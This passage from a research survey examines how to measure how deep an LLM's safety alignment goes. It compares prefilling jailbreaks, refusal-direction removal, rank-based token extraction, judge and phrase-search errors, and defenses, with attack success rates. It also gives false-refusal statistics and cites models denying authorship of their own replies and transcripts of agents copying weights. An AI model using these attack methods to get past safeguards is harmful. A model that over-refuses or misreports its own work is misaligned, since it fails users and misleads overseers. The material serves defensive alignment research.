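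Inserted reasoning had a similar flaw. With closed models, the team had to put an imitation reasoning block in the visible reply, as Brůna and colleagues did. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged such text, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mostly the visible reasoning marker, which it rarely writes for casual questions. For prefilled answers, it most often cited a mismatched voice (77%). Researchers can find such errors by reading the raw requests, and fix them by removing anything the model's own replies wouldn't contain.

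Evaluators should check that the interface continues the prefilled text. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider on three unfinished harmless sentences each, and only 23 combinations continued all three. A service that discards the prefill and starts a fresh reply would make any model look unaffected by prefilling.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 500 transcripts of AI agents doing seriously harmful things, such as copying a model's weights without permission. They then had each tested model write the next message as if it had written the earlier ones. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of cases.

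The team had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved this way, so it couldn't measure false positives. A model may deny writing something because it disapproves of it. A denial can also mean little, since the newer Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything on coding tasks, including most of its own successful work. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were instead more likely to claim a coding attempt if it had succeeded.

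Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that no model reliably recognizes a reply that a prefill produced. They tested ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. After each prefilled reply, they asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Where the prefill had changed whether the reply was safe, the models answered that it was intended 25.3% of the time on average.

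Three-quarters of these replies were therefore disowned or at least not claimed. That share is higher than Opus 4.5's 35% detection rate, but it can overstate detection because small models often disown ordinary replies too. Across all requests, Llama-3.2-3B claimed only 20.0% of the replies it wrote without a prefill and 13.9% of those it wrote with one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the difference between the two rates, the recognition gap. On requests where the prefill changed the outcome, the gap was largest for Qwen3-14B, at 74 points, and small or negative for the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

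Most of this gap seems to come from refusal training. Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models to remove the direction in the hidden states that controls refusal, and every gap shrank to within 6 points of zero. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gaps of the four smaller models, so the refusal direction isn't the only cause. When they replaced the harmful prefills with harmless, off-topic ones of the same length as another control, the Qwen models' gaps vanished, but the Gemma models' gaps were at least as large as before. The Qwen models had therefore been reacting to harmful content, while the Gemma models had been reacting at least partly to text that was out of place.

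The wording of the question mattered here too. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models nearly always said no, with or without a prefill. Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to answer the accident question correctly. The training widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but most of the nine then complied with prefilling attacks more often, by up to 29 points. A model can evidently get better at disowning a prefilled reply while becoming more likely to continue one.

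The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues found detection almost entirely in Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash. The three open-weight models they tested, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing in the main test. When the team switched to 331 questions about ethics and AI misbehavior, Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing. Opus 4.5 blamed the question or called the text its own mistake. Harmful content thus triggers a trained objection, which counts as a rejection under Nguyen and colleagues' question even if the model hasn't recognized the text as foreign.

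Model size probably matters as well. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's next-token predictions, as models read their own replies and those of others. Models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain when reading their own text, but at about 70 billion, average entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token lower on their own text. Awareness of the prefill is therefore likely to distort results least on the open-weight models where outsiders can still vary prefills freely.

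Neither study varied the length of the prefill, so the effect of awareness on the threshold is uncertain. If awareness returns the same share of replies to the Assistant at every length, it lowers the plateau but barely moves the threshold, as learned recovery does. If longer prefills are easier to detect because they contain more clues, the curve could rise and then fall, and a single threshold would describe it badly.

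### Text that another model wrote

The best-known refusal curves come from answers that one model wrote and another continued. This can make the measured depth misleading even if the second model never reports anything unusual. G. and Lindsey compared five chat models from different developers and found that each was most certain of the next token when reading its own replies. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such effect with its own text.

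Post-training creates the difference. In OLMo-3-32B, the base model treated all the replies alike. After supervised fine-tuning, the model became more certain when reading its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

Prefills that the chat model didn't write complicate the most important control, which is to run the same prefills on the base model. Such text makes the chat model's predictions less certain, but the base model's stay about as certain as on any other text. Part of the gap between their thresholds may therefore come from the source of the text rather than the depth of the training. Less certain predictions also make sampled continuations more varied, which probably makes the curve rise more gradually.

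Taking the prefill from a different outside model doesn't solve this. When Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns with text from six other models, suspicion depended mainly on which model was being tested and hardly on which of the six had written the text. Researchers can instead sample prefills from the tested model under a role instruction, or from a copy with its refusals removed, and check whether the threshold differs from the one measured with another model's text.

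### Prefills that already contain the answer

A prefill usually has to be relevant to work. *Prefill-level Jailbreak*, a 2025 study of attacks on hosted models, found that irrelevant prefills led to harmful replies only 1% to 8% of the time, and cites this as evidence that adding text to the assistant's turn isn't enough. But as a relevant prefill gets longer, it eventually contains the behavior that the experiment is supposed to measure.

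The measured depth can be misleading if the judge scores the prefill along with the model's continuation. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a researcher prefills a reply that names the murderer at token 30. Even if the model then stops and apologizes, a judge who reads the whole reply will find that it reveals the ending. The same will happen with every longer prefill, so the measured attack success rate will reach 100% because of the researcher's text, however well the model recovers.

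Scoring only the new text avoids this error but creates a smaller one. If the prefill already names the murderer, the model has nothing left to reveal, so a continuation about the novel's setting could count as either recovery or compliance. It is better to ask for two things, such as the murderer and the motive, and score only the one the prefill doesn't mention. Researchers can also have the judge score each prefill alone, and use only prefills shorter than those the judge starts to count as successes by themselves.

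### Judges that read the prefill

The protocol for testing characters requires hiding the prefill from the judge, so the judge reads a continuation that starts mid-sentence. In the test with harmful agents, Wang and colleagues instead showed the judge the earlier messages as context and told it to score only the new one. Neither choice is clearly right, so it makes sense to score a sample both ways and report the difference.

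The instruction may not be enough, because a judge's scores shift with tone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared answers with versions rewritten in a fearful tone, which were meant to contain the same information. Ratings on a ten-point scale fell by 0.44 points with Llama 2 as the judge, 0.86 with Vicuna and 1.95 with Qwen3. These ratings measured quality, not harm, but an eager prefill could plausibly shift a harm score too.

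Whether a curve has a threshold can depend on which judge is used. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) tests requests that break off mid-sentence, which, like a prefill, leave the model something to finish. The table gives the attack success rates that four judges assigned to the same outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Judge | Complete requests | Incomplete requests |
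|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.9% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.1% | 55.2% |
| Human raters | 24.8% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5.7% | 18.1% |

All four judges rate incomplete requests as more effective. But if the second column were a point on a prefill curve, it would be past the 50% threshold for only two of the four. The choice of judge affects comparisons between conditions much less than it affects whether a result passes an absolute threshold, which is another reason to measure the halfway point of each curve's own range.

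A classifier's errors can also be mostly in one direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 matched human labels on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five disagreements were safe replies that it labeled compliant. The older Llama Guard that Vega and colleagues used in 2023 mostly made the opposite error. Researchers therefore can't just reuse a correction from an earlier study. They need people to label a sample of the new replies, preferably some from each prefill length.

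Some researchers prefill the judge itself to make it answer in a fixed format, which can ruin the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), an interpretability paper, used Claude models to compare two methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored one method 83.1% of the time without a prefill and 49.1% with a prefill, which is about chance. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the same method rose from 62.7% to 82.7% with a prefill.

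### Searching for refusal phrases

Many refusal curves depend on a search for stock refusal phrases, which can mistake a compliant reply for a refusal or miss a refusal that is worded differently. The search in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful attack if it has at least 10 characters, isn't an error message and contains none of 30 such phrases.

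In the best available check, searching for set phrases missed refusals much more often than it wrongly flagged other replies. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), people labelled 200 replies from 32 models and identified 94 refusals. A search for 31 phrases missed 41 of those refusals, though 93% of the replies it flagged were refusals. A language model trained to judge refusals found 92.6% of the 94.

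An invented refusal curve shows the effect on the threshold. The last column shows the result if the search finds 56.4% of refusals at every length, as in that check, and makes no other errors.

| Prefill length | True refusal rate | Rate found by phrase search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 95% | 54% |
| 5 tokens | 80% | 45% |
| 10 tokens | 60% | 34% |
| 20 tokens | 30% | 17% |

With linear interpolation, the true curve falls to 50% refusal at about 13 tokens and the measured curve at about 2. But both curves fall to half their starting refusal rates at about 14 tokens.

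That correction works only if the search misses the same share of refusals at every length, and it probably misses more after a prefill. Stock refusal phrases usually come at the start of a reply, and a model that changes course mid-sentence tends to use other words. Among the cases where Opus 4.5 resisted an insertion in the preference test, 63% contained a soft turn such as "actually" or "on reflection", and 40% drifted to the usual answer without comment.

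Phrase searches also get worse when researchers have weakened a model's refusals by other means. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tests ways of removing refusal from a model's weights. In its tests, chance-corrected agreement between a phrase search and an automatic judge fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.40 on 42 altered ones. Over the first 100 tokens, the two methods gave nearly the same average refusal rate, but they differed by 7 points on a typical model, with the search higher on some models and lower on others. Over whole replies, the search counted 8.4 points more refusals, mainly because of phrases that appeared after the first 100 tokens.

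Base models need a separate check because an empty reply contains no harmful text. In the test of incomplete requests, the Llama-3.1-8B base model ended its text almost immediately when given complete requests, and its recorded success rate was 0%. A search for refusal phrases would have found none in the same outputs. Empty replies should have their own category.

### The same words in more tokens

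Token counts depend on the tokenizer, which differs between model families. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 9 tokens in Claude and 5 in Gemini or Grok. Ordinary English prose varies less, but the differences between languages are large.

*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) reported that Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as English for the same content in ChatGPT's tokenizer. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap by different amounts. The table shows how many tokens the same sentences need in Marathi and Hindi for every token in English. The first two rows come from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) and the last from *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026).

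| Tokenizer | Marathi | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.04 | 4.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.57 |

If a 10-token English prefill is just enough to bring out a character, its Marathi translation would take about 50 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and 18 with GPT-4o's. With GPT-4's tokenizer, a researcher who counted tokens would conclude that the Assistant is five times harder to displace in Marathi, though both prefills mean the same thing. Cutting prefills at 10 tokens in both languages would also mislead, because the Marathi prefill would contain only about as much as two English tokens.

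Counting characters removes most of this error. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) finds that almost all the languages it compares need 0.9 to 1.3 times as many characters as English to convey the same information. Characters can also be counted without access to a model's tokenizer. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer of its current Claude models, so *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) had to get its token counts by sending nearly 8,000 sentences to Anthropic's token-counting service and subtracting a fixed overhead of 7 tokens per message.

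### Counting bits instead of tokens

Characters still treat every part of a prefill as equal, although some words are far more surprising than others. An alternative is to measure how improbable the whole prefill is for the tested model. For a prefill $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ this is

$$I_M = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log_2 P_M(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}),$$

in bits, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. A prefill of $I_M$ bits is an opening that the model would write by itself once in $2^{I_M}$ replies.

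Texts with the same number of tokens can differ greatly on this scale. G. and Lindsey's measurements of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct give a rough idea of the range. The model's median entropy was 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats (2.5 bits) on ordinary web text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, not how improbable the next tokens turned out to be, but the two usually rise and fall together.

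Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and a developer prefills one of two openings, each six tokens long if the comma counts as one.

| Token | Plain opening | Probability | Bits | Keeper's opening | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To | 1/4 | 2.0 | Aye | 1 in a million | 19.9 |
| 2 | descale | 1/2 | 1.0 | , | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | your | 1/2 | 1.0 | the | 1/32 | 5.0 |
| 4 | kettle | 0.99 | 0.0 | kettle | 1/16 | 4.0 |
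| 5 | , | 0.99 | 0.0 | weeps | 1/4,096 | 12.0 |
| 6 | fill | 1/4 | 2.0 | salt | 1/16 | 4.0 |
| Total | | | 6.0 | | | 45.9 |

The model would write the plain opening in about one of 65 replies, and the keeper's opening in about one of 66 trillion. A study that reported only "a six-token prefill" would not distinguish between them.

Measuring depth in bits also reduces the problem with languages. If a tokenizer splits a Marathi word into five pieces, the later pieces are usually easy to predict from the earlier ones and add little to the total. Bits also show a difference between chat and base models that token counts hide. If a chat model starts its answer to a harmful request with an agreeing word 0.1% of the time and its base model does so 70% of the time, that word counts as about 10 bits for the chat model and about half a bit for the base model.

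A high total doesn't by itself bring out a character, though. Six random words might come to 100 bits and suggest no speaker in particular. As in the mixture of two characters, what matters is how much likelier the text is for the keeper. Let $I_A$ be the number of bits in the same prefill for the keeper, with the model instructed to play that role as a stand-in. If the keeper's prior weight is $a$, the probability that the keeper is speaking after the prefill is

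$$2^{\,I_M - I_A - \log_2(1/a)}.$$

Suppose the second opening is also fairly unusual for the keeper, at 27 bits. With a prior weight of one in a million, or 19.9 bits, the exponent is 45.9 − 27 − 19.9 = −1, so the probability is 50% and the six-token prefill is exactly at the threshold. If the opening were rarer for the keeper, at 30 bits, the same prefill would give a probability of only about 6%.

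Nobody seems to have plotted a curve of this kind. The closest work is by Nguyen and colleagues, who chose their prefills by likelihood. They dropped any candidate whose negative log-likelihood under the tested model was 15 or more (about 22 bits if the figure is a total in nats) and preferred the more likely of the rest. On two of their four collections of requests, almost no candidate passed, so they used a short stock phrase of agreement instead. They didn't report how the results varied with improbability.

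Tokens are still the better unit for locating where in a reply post-training has changed a model, and anyone can count them if the tokenizer is public. Measuring depth in bits requires the model's own probabilities for text supplied to it. Computing them takes one forward pass with an open-weight model, so a study can plot the same continuations against both units.

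## Can training make alignment deeper, and would the measure show it?

Training can enable a model to refuse much further into a reply than it otherwise would. In the best-known experiment, training on a few hundred examples of refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer cut the success rate of short prefilling attacks more than tenfold. Longer prefills and unusual sampling methods still defeat such training, and a curve of attack success against prefill length may not show either weakness. Most later defenses target only refusal, so they provide little evidence about whether the model also keeps its character.

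### Training on recoveries

Ordinary safety training rarely makes a model continue from partway through a harmful answer, so Qi and colleagues built training examples for this case. Each of their 256 triplets contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In a harmless version, a chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel would be given a reply that starts "The murderer turns out to be the" and trained to continue with "I can't reveal the ending."

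The training minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. In half of the draws $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term pairs harmless instructions $x'$ with the replies $y'$ that the model gave before this training, so that its ordinary behavior stays the same. The first term counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model never gets credit for writing the harmful part.

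The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after.

| Attack on the same set of harmful requests | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for odd strings | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

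The training reduced the model's general quality slightly. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The trained model also kept more of its safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, although fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

The model became more resistant to both attacks in the last two rows of the table, even though the training included neither. The improvement is smaller than for prefills, probably because these attacks can also weaken the refusal itself, while a prefill leaves the request unchanged.

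After recovery training, the attack success rate is very low and barely changes with prefill length. It never gets near 50%, so the model has no threshold length in the tested range. Learned recovery should produce this lower plateau rather than move the threshold a few tokens further on. The weak dependence on length suggests that the remaining successes come mostly from particular requests or from the judge's mistakes.

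### A general rule or a later boundary?

All four prefill lengths in the table lie within the 1 to 100 tokens that the training covered. The model could have learned to stop whenever its reply has turned harmful, which would work at any length, or to refuse anywhere in the first hundred tokens, which would fail soon after that.

Zhang and colleagues gave a Gemma-2-9B model with this kind of training a 500-token harmful prefill. On four collections of harmful requests, it refused 58.1% (AdvBench), 56.0% (JailbreakBench), 47.0% (HEx-PHI) and 61.3% (StrongREJECT). The original Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of each. Refusal in recovery-trained models fell steadily as the prefill grew, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training "merely pushes the failure point deeper". They expect an arms race between the length of attacks and the length of training examples.

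That conclusion is too harsh. Gemma kept about half of its refusals at 500 tokens. If its training examples also stopped at 100 tokens, as Llama-2's did, then it had learned something more general than a position, because a model that had learned only to refuse up to that cutoff would have refused almost nothing at 500. The rule it learned still weakened with distance.

The original Gemma-2-9B stops refusing within tens of prefilled tokens, while the trained version still refuses about half the time at 500, so its halfway point is at least ten times as far into the reply. A study that stopped at 40 tokens would have found no halfway point for the trained version and might have reported that its alignment no longer had a limit. Failing to find a halfway point therefore means little unless the longest prefill tested is also reported.

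Some of the decline could come from the style of the prefills rather than their length, because the fine-tuned GPT model that wrote them may not match the style of the harmful answers in the training data. Detecting refusals by searching for stock phrases is less of a problem here than for most models, because recovery training teaches a model to switch abruptly to a stock refusal.

Developers could extend the training range to 500 or 5,000 tokens, but they would need long harmful answers to train on, and the protection might still stop at a later position. They could train on examples at several widely spaced lengths and test at lengths in between and beyond to see whether the model learns a more general rule or just covers more positions.

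### Why a probable refusal may not be enough

Recovery training makes a refusal the most probable continuation of a harmful opening. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this leaves a weakness, because the tokens that would continue the harmful answer keep a high rank. A token can lose nearly all of its probability and still be the second most probable.

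The chatbot must not reveal the murderer, but its reply has been prefilled with text ending in "The murderer is". The table gives invented probabilities for the next token, with ranks in brackets.

| Next token | Before training | Probability changed | Probability and rank changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" (continues the answer) | 0.70 (1st) | 0.007 (2nd) | 0.000001 (far down) |
| "Lady" (continues the answer) | 0.20 (2nd) | 0.002 (3rd) | 0.000001 (far down) |
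| "I" (begins a refusal) | 0.0001 (far down) | 0.99 (1st) | 0.99 (1st) |
| "Sorry" (begins a refusal) | 0.00005 (far down) | near 0 (far down) | 0.008 (2nd) |

A simplified model shows why training tends to stop at the middle column. Suppose each token $v$ has its own adjustable score $z_v$, and a token's probability is its share of the total of $e^{z_v}$. If the loss is $-\log P(r)$ for the refusal token $r$, its gradient with respect to the score of any other token $v$ is $P(v)$. Training therefore lowers the scores of the likeliest wrong tokens fastest, but more slowly as they become less likely. The probabilities of two wrong tokens can converge, but their order doesn't change. Once the refusal token has a probability of 0.99, the gradients for all the other tokens sum to only 0.01. Real models don't adjust each score separately, so the order can change somewhat, but the loss does little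 to change it.

Under ordinary sampling, the chatbot is almost equally safe in the middle and right columns, revealing the ending at most about 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the untrained model is about 9 in both. Neither a prefill curve nor a per-token KL curve would distinguish them.

The difference matters when the person running the model controls how tokens are chosen. With an open-weight model, that person can pass over the refusal and take another token from the list. *Matching Ranks Over Probability* reports that a simple extension of prefilling, which exploits this choice, extracted harmful content from models with recovery training. A hosted service that picks the tokens itself is much less exposed.

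This is also a limit of measuring depth in bits. In the middle column, choosing "the" takes about 7 bits, so 20 such choices in a row would total more than 140 bits and make the model look very hard to divert. But the person making those choices doesn't need to know how the answer goes, because the model ranks the next word near the top of its list every time. Bits measure how far someone departs from the model's own behavior, but they don't measure how much knowledge or effort that takes.

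The paper proposes PRESTO (prefill attention stopping), which penalizes attention to the harmful prefilled tokens during training. This fits Alex Kwon's finding that blocking attention to the prefill brings back some refusals in a small chat model. A model that barely uses the harmful opening should be less likely to rank its natural continuation highly. Under the rank-based attack, PRESTO improved the mean StrongREJECT score, an automatic rating of how harmful replies are, by 4.7 times in the best case across three open models.

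### Preference training in stages

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained on the usual pairs of one safe and one unsafe reply, but changed the order of the examples and the point of comparison. They started from three chat models whose refusals others had already removed, so nearly all the safety they measured came from their own training.

Their method first ranks the pairs by difficulty. Before training, the model answers each request, and a pair counts as easy if that answer resembles the safe reply more than the unsafe one. DPO then runs in three stages from easy to hard, and within each stage the harder pairs are added gradually. After each stage, the model becomes the reference model for the next.

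The change of reference probably prolongs learning, because DPO's gradient shrinks as the model's preference for the safe reply grows beyond the reference model's. With the scaling parameter of 0.1 that Kumar and colleagues used, a gain of 40 nats would reduce the gradient's common factor from 0.5 to about 0.02. Making the current model the reference resets the factor to 0.5. The measured preference for safe replies jumped at each change of stage, although each stage also brought new examples.

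Kumar and colleagues tested prefills at one length only, the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Model | Refusals removed, no new training | Ordinary DPO | Staged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

The judge read the prefill together with the continuation, so it may have counted some replies as harmful because of words the model didn't write. This would raise the harmful rates in every column and make the staged method look worse than it is. Qwen3-8B remained at 43.0% with only updated reference models and at 44.6% with only the gradual ordering, so the method needs both.

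To check depth, they fed the models 200 unsafe replies and measured how much less likely training had made each token. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the drop in log-probability was 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 and 8,000 times less likely, respectively.

These results show a problem with measuring depth by token probabilities. Even ordinary DPO made unsafe tokens much less likely deep into the reply, yet 34% to 60% of the 20-token prefills still worked. A model can make one wording very unlikely and still give the same harmful answer in other words. The drop in probability also doesn't show what the model would write instead, which could be a refusal, a vague answer or nonsense. Testing continuations at several lengths would be more informative here than a longer probability curve.

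The study also found a problem in the data that developers often use for such training. Of 92,840 preference pairs in two public collections, only 10,931 had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one. In one collection, 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe. A model trained on the uncleaned pairs would get conflicting signals at every token position, not just the later ones.

### Several independent ways to refuse

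Many chat models depend heavily on one direction in their hidden states to refuse, and removing it eliminates most refusals. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to refuse in several independent ways. Their procedure finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from the hidden states, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests again. It then finds the direction the model now relies on, removes both directions, and trains again, for ten rounds. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

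They prefilled five models with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of an agreeing sentence. Averaged over models and lengths, the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5%, with no clear rise between 5 and 25 tokens. Llama-3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% and accounts for about 17 points of the 21.7% average.

The Llama-3 result is surprising because the training otherwise worked best on this model. Attacks through the user's message succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions at once, the share of harmful replies rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained by removing just one direction per round, the same test raised it to 97%. Llama-3 had therefore learned to refuse in many ways, but nearly always at the start of a reply. This makes sense because every refusal in the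 training data starts at the first token, but it is unclear why the other models also learned to refuse after a prefill. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills.

Their tests of recovery training showed the opposite combination. They disguised harmful requests by reversing the word order, and a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B gave harmful replies to 82.0% of them, the same rate as the original model. The disguise had cut activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity cut the rate to 0%, while a random change of the same size left it at 80.0%, so the model still depended on a single way of refusing.

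How late a model can refuse is therefore a separate property from how many ways it has of refusing, and a prefill curve measures only how late it can refuse. Combining the two kinds of training seems worth trying, because each addresses a weakness the other leaves.

### Restoring refusal while the model writes

A developer can also intervene during generation without changing the weights, as in Zhang and colleagues' checks with a new assistant header. *J-Anchor* describes another method of this kind. It tracks two groups of words, one about refusal and one about harm, using the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state into words the model is inclined to produce. Both signals weaken as a prefill grows, but by the end of the prefill the refusal signal has fallen to its level on harmless requests, while the harm signal is still above that level.

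The method reads both signals at the assistant header, before any prefilled token has an effect. It scores each signal by how many standard deviations it lies above its average on harmless text. If the larger of the two is high enough, the defense switches on and sets a target for the refusal signal:

$$z^{*} = \rho\,\max\!\big(z_{\text{refusal}},\ z_{\text{harm}}\big).$$

When the refusal signal later falls below its target, the software adds just enough to the hidden state to bring it back. In an invented example, if the header's scores are 2 for refusal and 1 for harm, and $\rho$ is 3, the target is 6. If a prefill then lowers the refusal score to 0.2, the software adds 5.8. The researchers set $\rho$ to 2 or 3 depending on the model, which often pushes the signal well above its original strength, so "restoring" slightly understates what the method does.

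The table gives the range of attack success rates over three collections of harmful requests.

| Model | Short prefill, no defense | Short prefill, defended | 500 tokens, no defense | 500 tokens, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1–65.2% | 0–3.8% | 88.0–90.4% | 0–2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80.5–89.0% | 0–0.6% | 90.6–94.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.2–79.0% | 0–0.3% | 83.0–91.7% | 0–1.0% |

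Length still had some effect on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B. On the one collection reported, 11.5% of the 500-token attacks succeeded, compared with 3.8% of the short ones.

To test whether the refusal direction mattered, the researchers applied the same rule along random directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, 49.5% of short attacks still succeeded. On Gemma 4, only 0.3% did, about the same as with the refusal direction, so almost any disturbance seems to stop the harmful answer in that model. Similarly, Kwon found that replacing a hidden state made a small Qwen model refuse every request.

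These defenses work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them. A person who downloads an open-weight model can leave the extra software out, and a hosted service can block prefills more simply by rejecting them. Run-time methods are most useful to a service that wants to keep prefilling as a feature, or that worries about replies getting past their opening in other ways. They also complicate the measure, because the defended system would have a nearly flat prefill curve even though the model's weights and post-training are unchanged. A study of post-training depth has to test the model without such software.

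### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend* starts from the premise that the first tokens decide most of what follows, and uses them for an explicit decision. At each turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label, "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the right label. The researchers built each conversation to be either harmful or harmless, so a program can check the label without a judge. The model must also write a reply to earn the reward, because otherwise it could score well by writing the label and stopping.

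The training was meant to defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Averaged over five collections of such conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Without training, the system prompt that asks for the assessment raised Llama's share only to 66.3%, so most of its gain came from training.

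The results don't include a curve by prefill length, which would be hard to define. When the researchers forced the label to "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even before training. Because the reply follows the label closely, whoever writes the label probably controls the reply. The gpt-oss models behaved this way when a prefill imitated their written safety check and reached the wrong conclusion. The method therefore makes the decision better informed but no harder to overwrite. It should help where users can write only their own messages, and much less where they can also write the model's turn.

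A measure of depth would need two starting points here. A prefill before the assessment tests whether the model still reasons its way to a refusal, and one after the label tests whether it can refuse once it has said it will comply. If a study reported only the first test, the model could look deeply aligned even if a prefill of a few tokens after the label still worked.

### The cost in false refusals

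A model that refuses everything would have a perfect prefill curve, so each result also requires testing the model on harmless requests. All of these studies use XSTest, a set of harmless questions worded to resemble dangerous ones.

| Defense | Model | False refusals without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Recovery training, tested by Coalson and Hong | Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 0% |
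| Recovery training, tested by Coalson and Hong | Llama-3-8B | 2% | 74% |
| Independent ways to refuse | Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 24% |
| Independent ways to refuse | Llama-3-8B | 2% | 8% |
| Staged DPO, compared with ordinary DPO | Llama-3-8B | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| *J-Anchor* | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| *ShallowDefend*, rule-based reward | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 20.4% |

Only the change within each row means much, because the studies measured refusals differently. The original Gemma-2-9B refused 14.0% of the questions in one study and none in another, which used only 50 of them and identified refusals by searching for stock phrases.

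Recovery training can work with little loss of usefulness, but Llama-3-8B lost a lot. That model still complied with 96.8% of ordinary instructions, so the added refusals were mostly of harmless questions with alarming words. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations over several turns, also fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. The 256 triplets and the weight $\alpha$ worked for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already unusually cautious, but they may be too strong for other models. Coalson and Hong's own method had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included 200 other XSTest questions.

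The staged method's near-zero rate is partly due to the models having no refusals to begin with. The method lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. *ShallowDefend* had larger side effects. On XSB, a second set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, false refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B.

The header checks from *Any-Depth Alignment* may also cause more unwanted refusals than first reported. The checks can only add refusals, so they can't bring the total below the model's own rate, and the 6.2% that Zhang and colleagues reported for Gemma-2-9B probably counts only replies that the checks stopped. *J-Anchor* counts all refusals and found that the checks raised the rate from 7.6% to 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 6.0% to 48.0% for Qwen3.5-4B. But those are different models, and a competing team ran the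 checks, perhaps without tuning them as carefully, so the true increase is probably between the two papers' figures.

### A deeper refusal or a deeper character?

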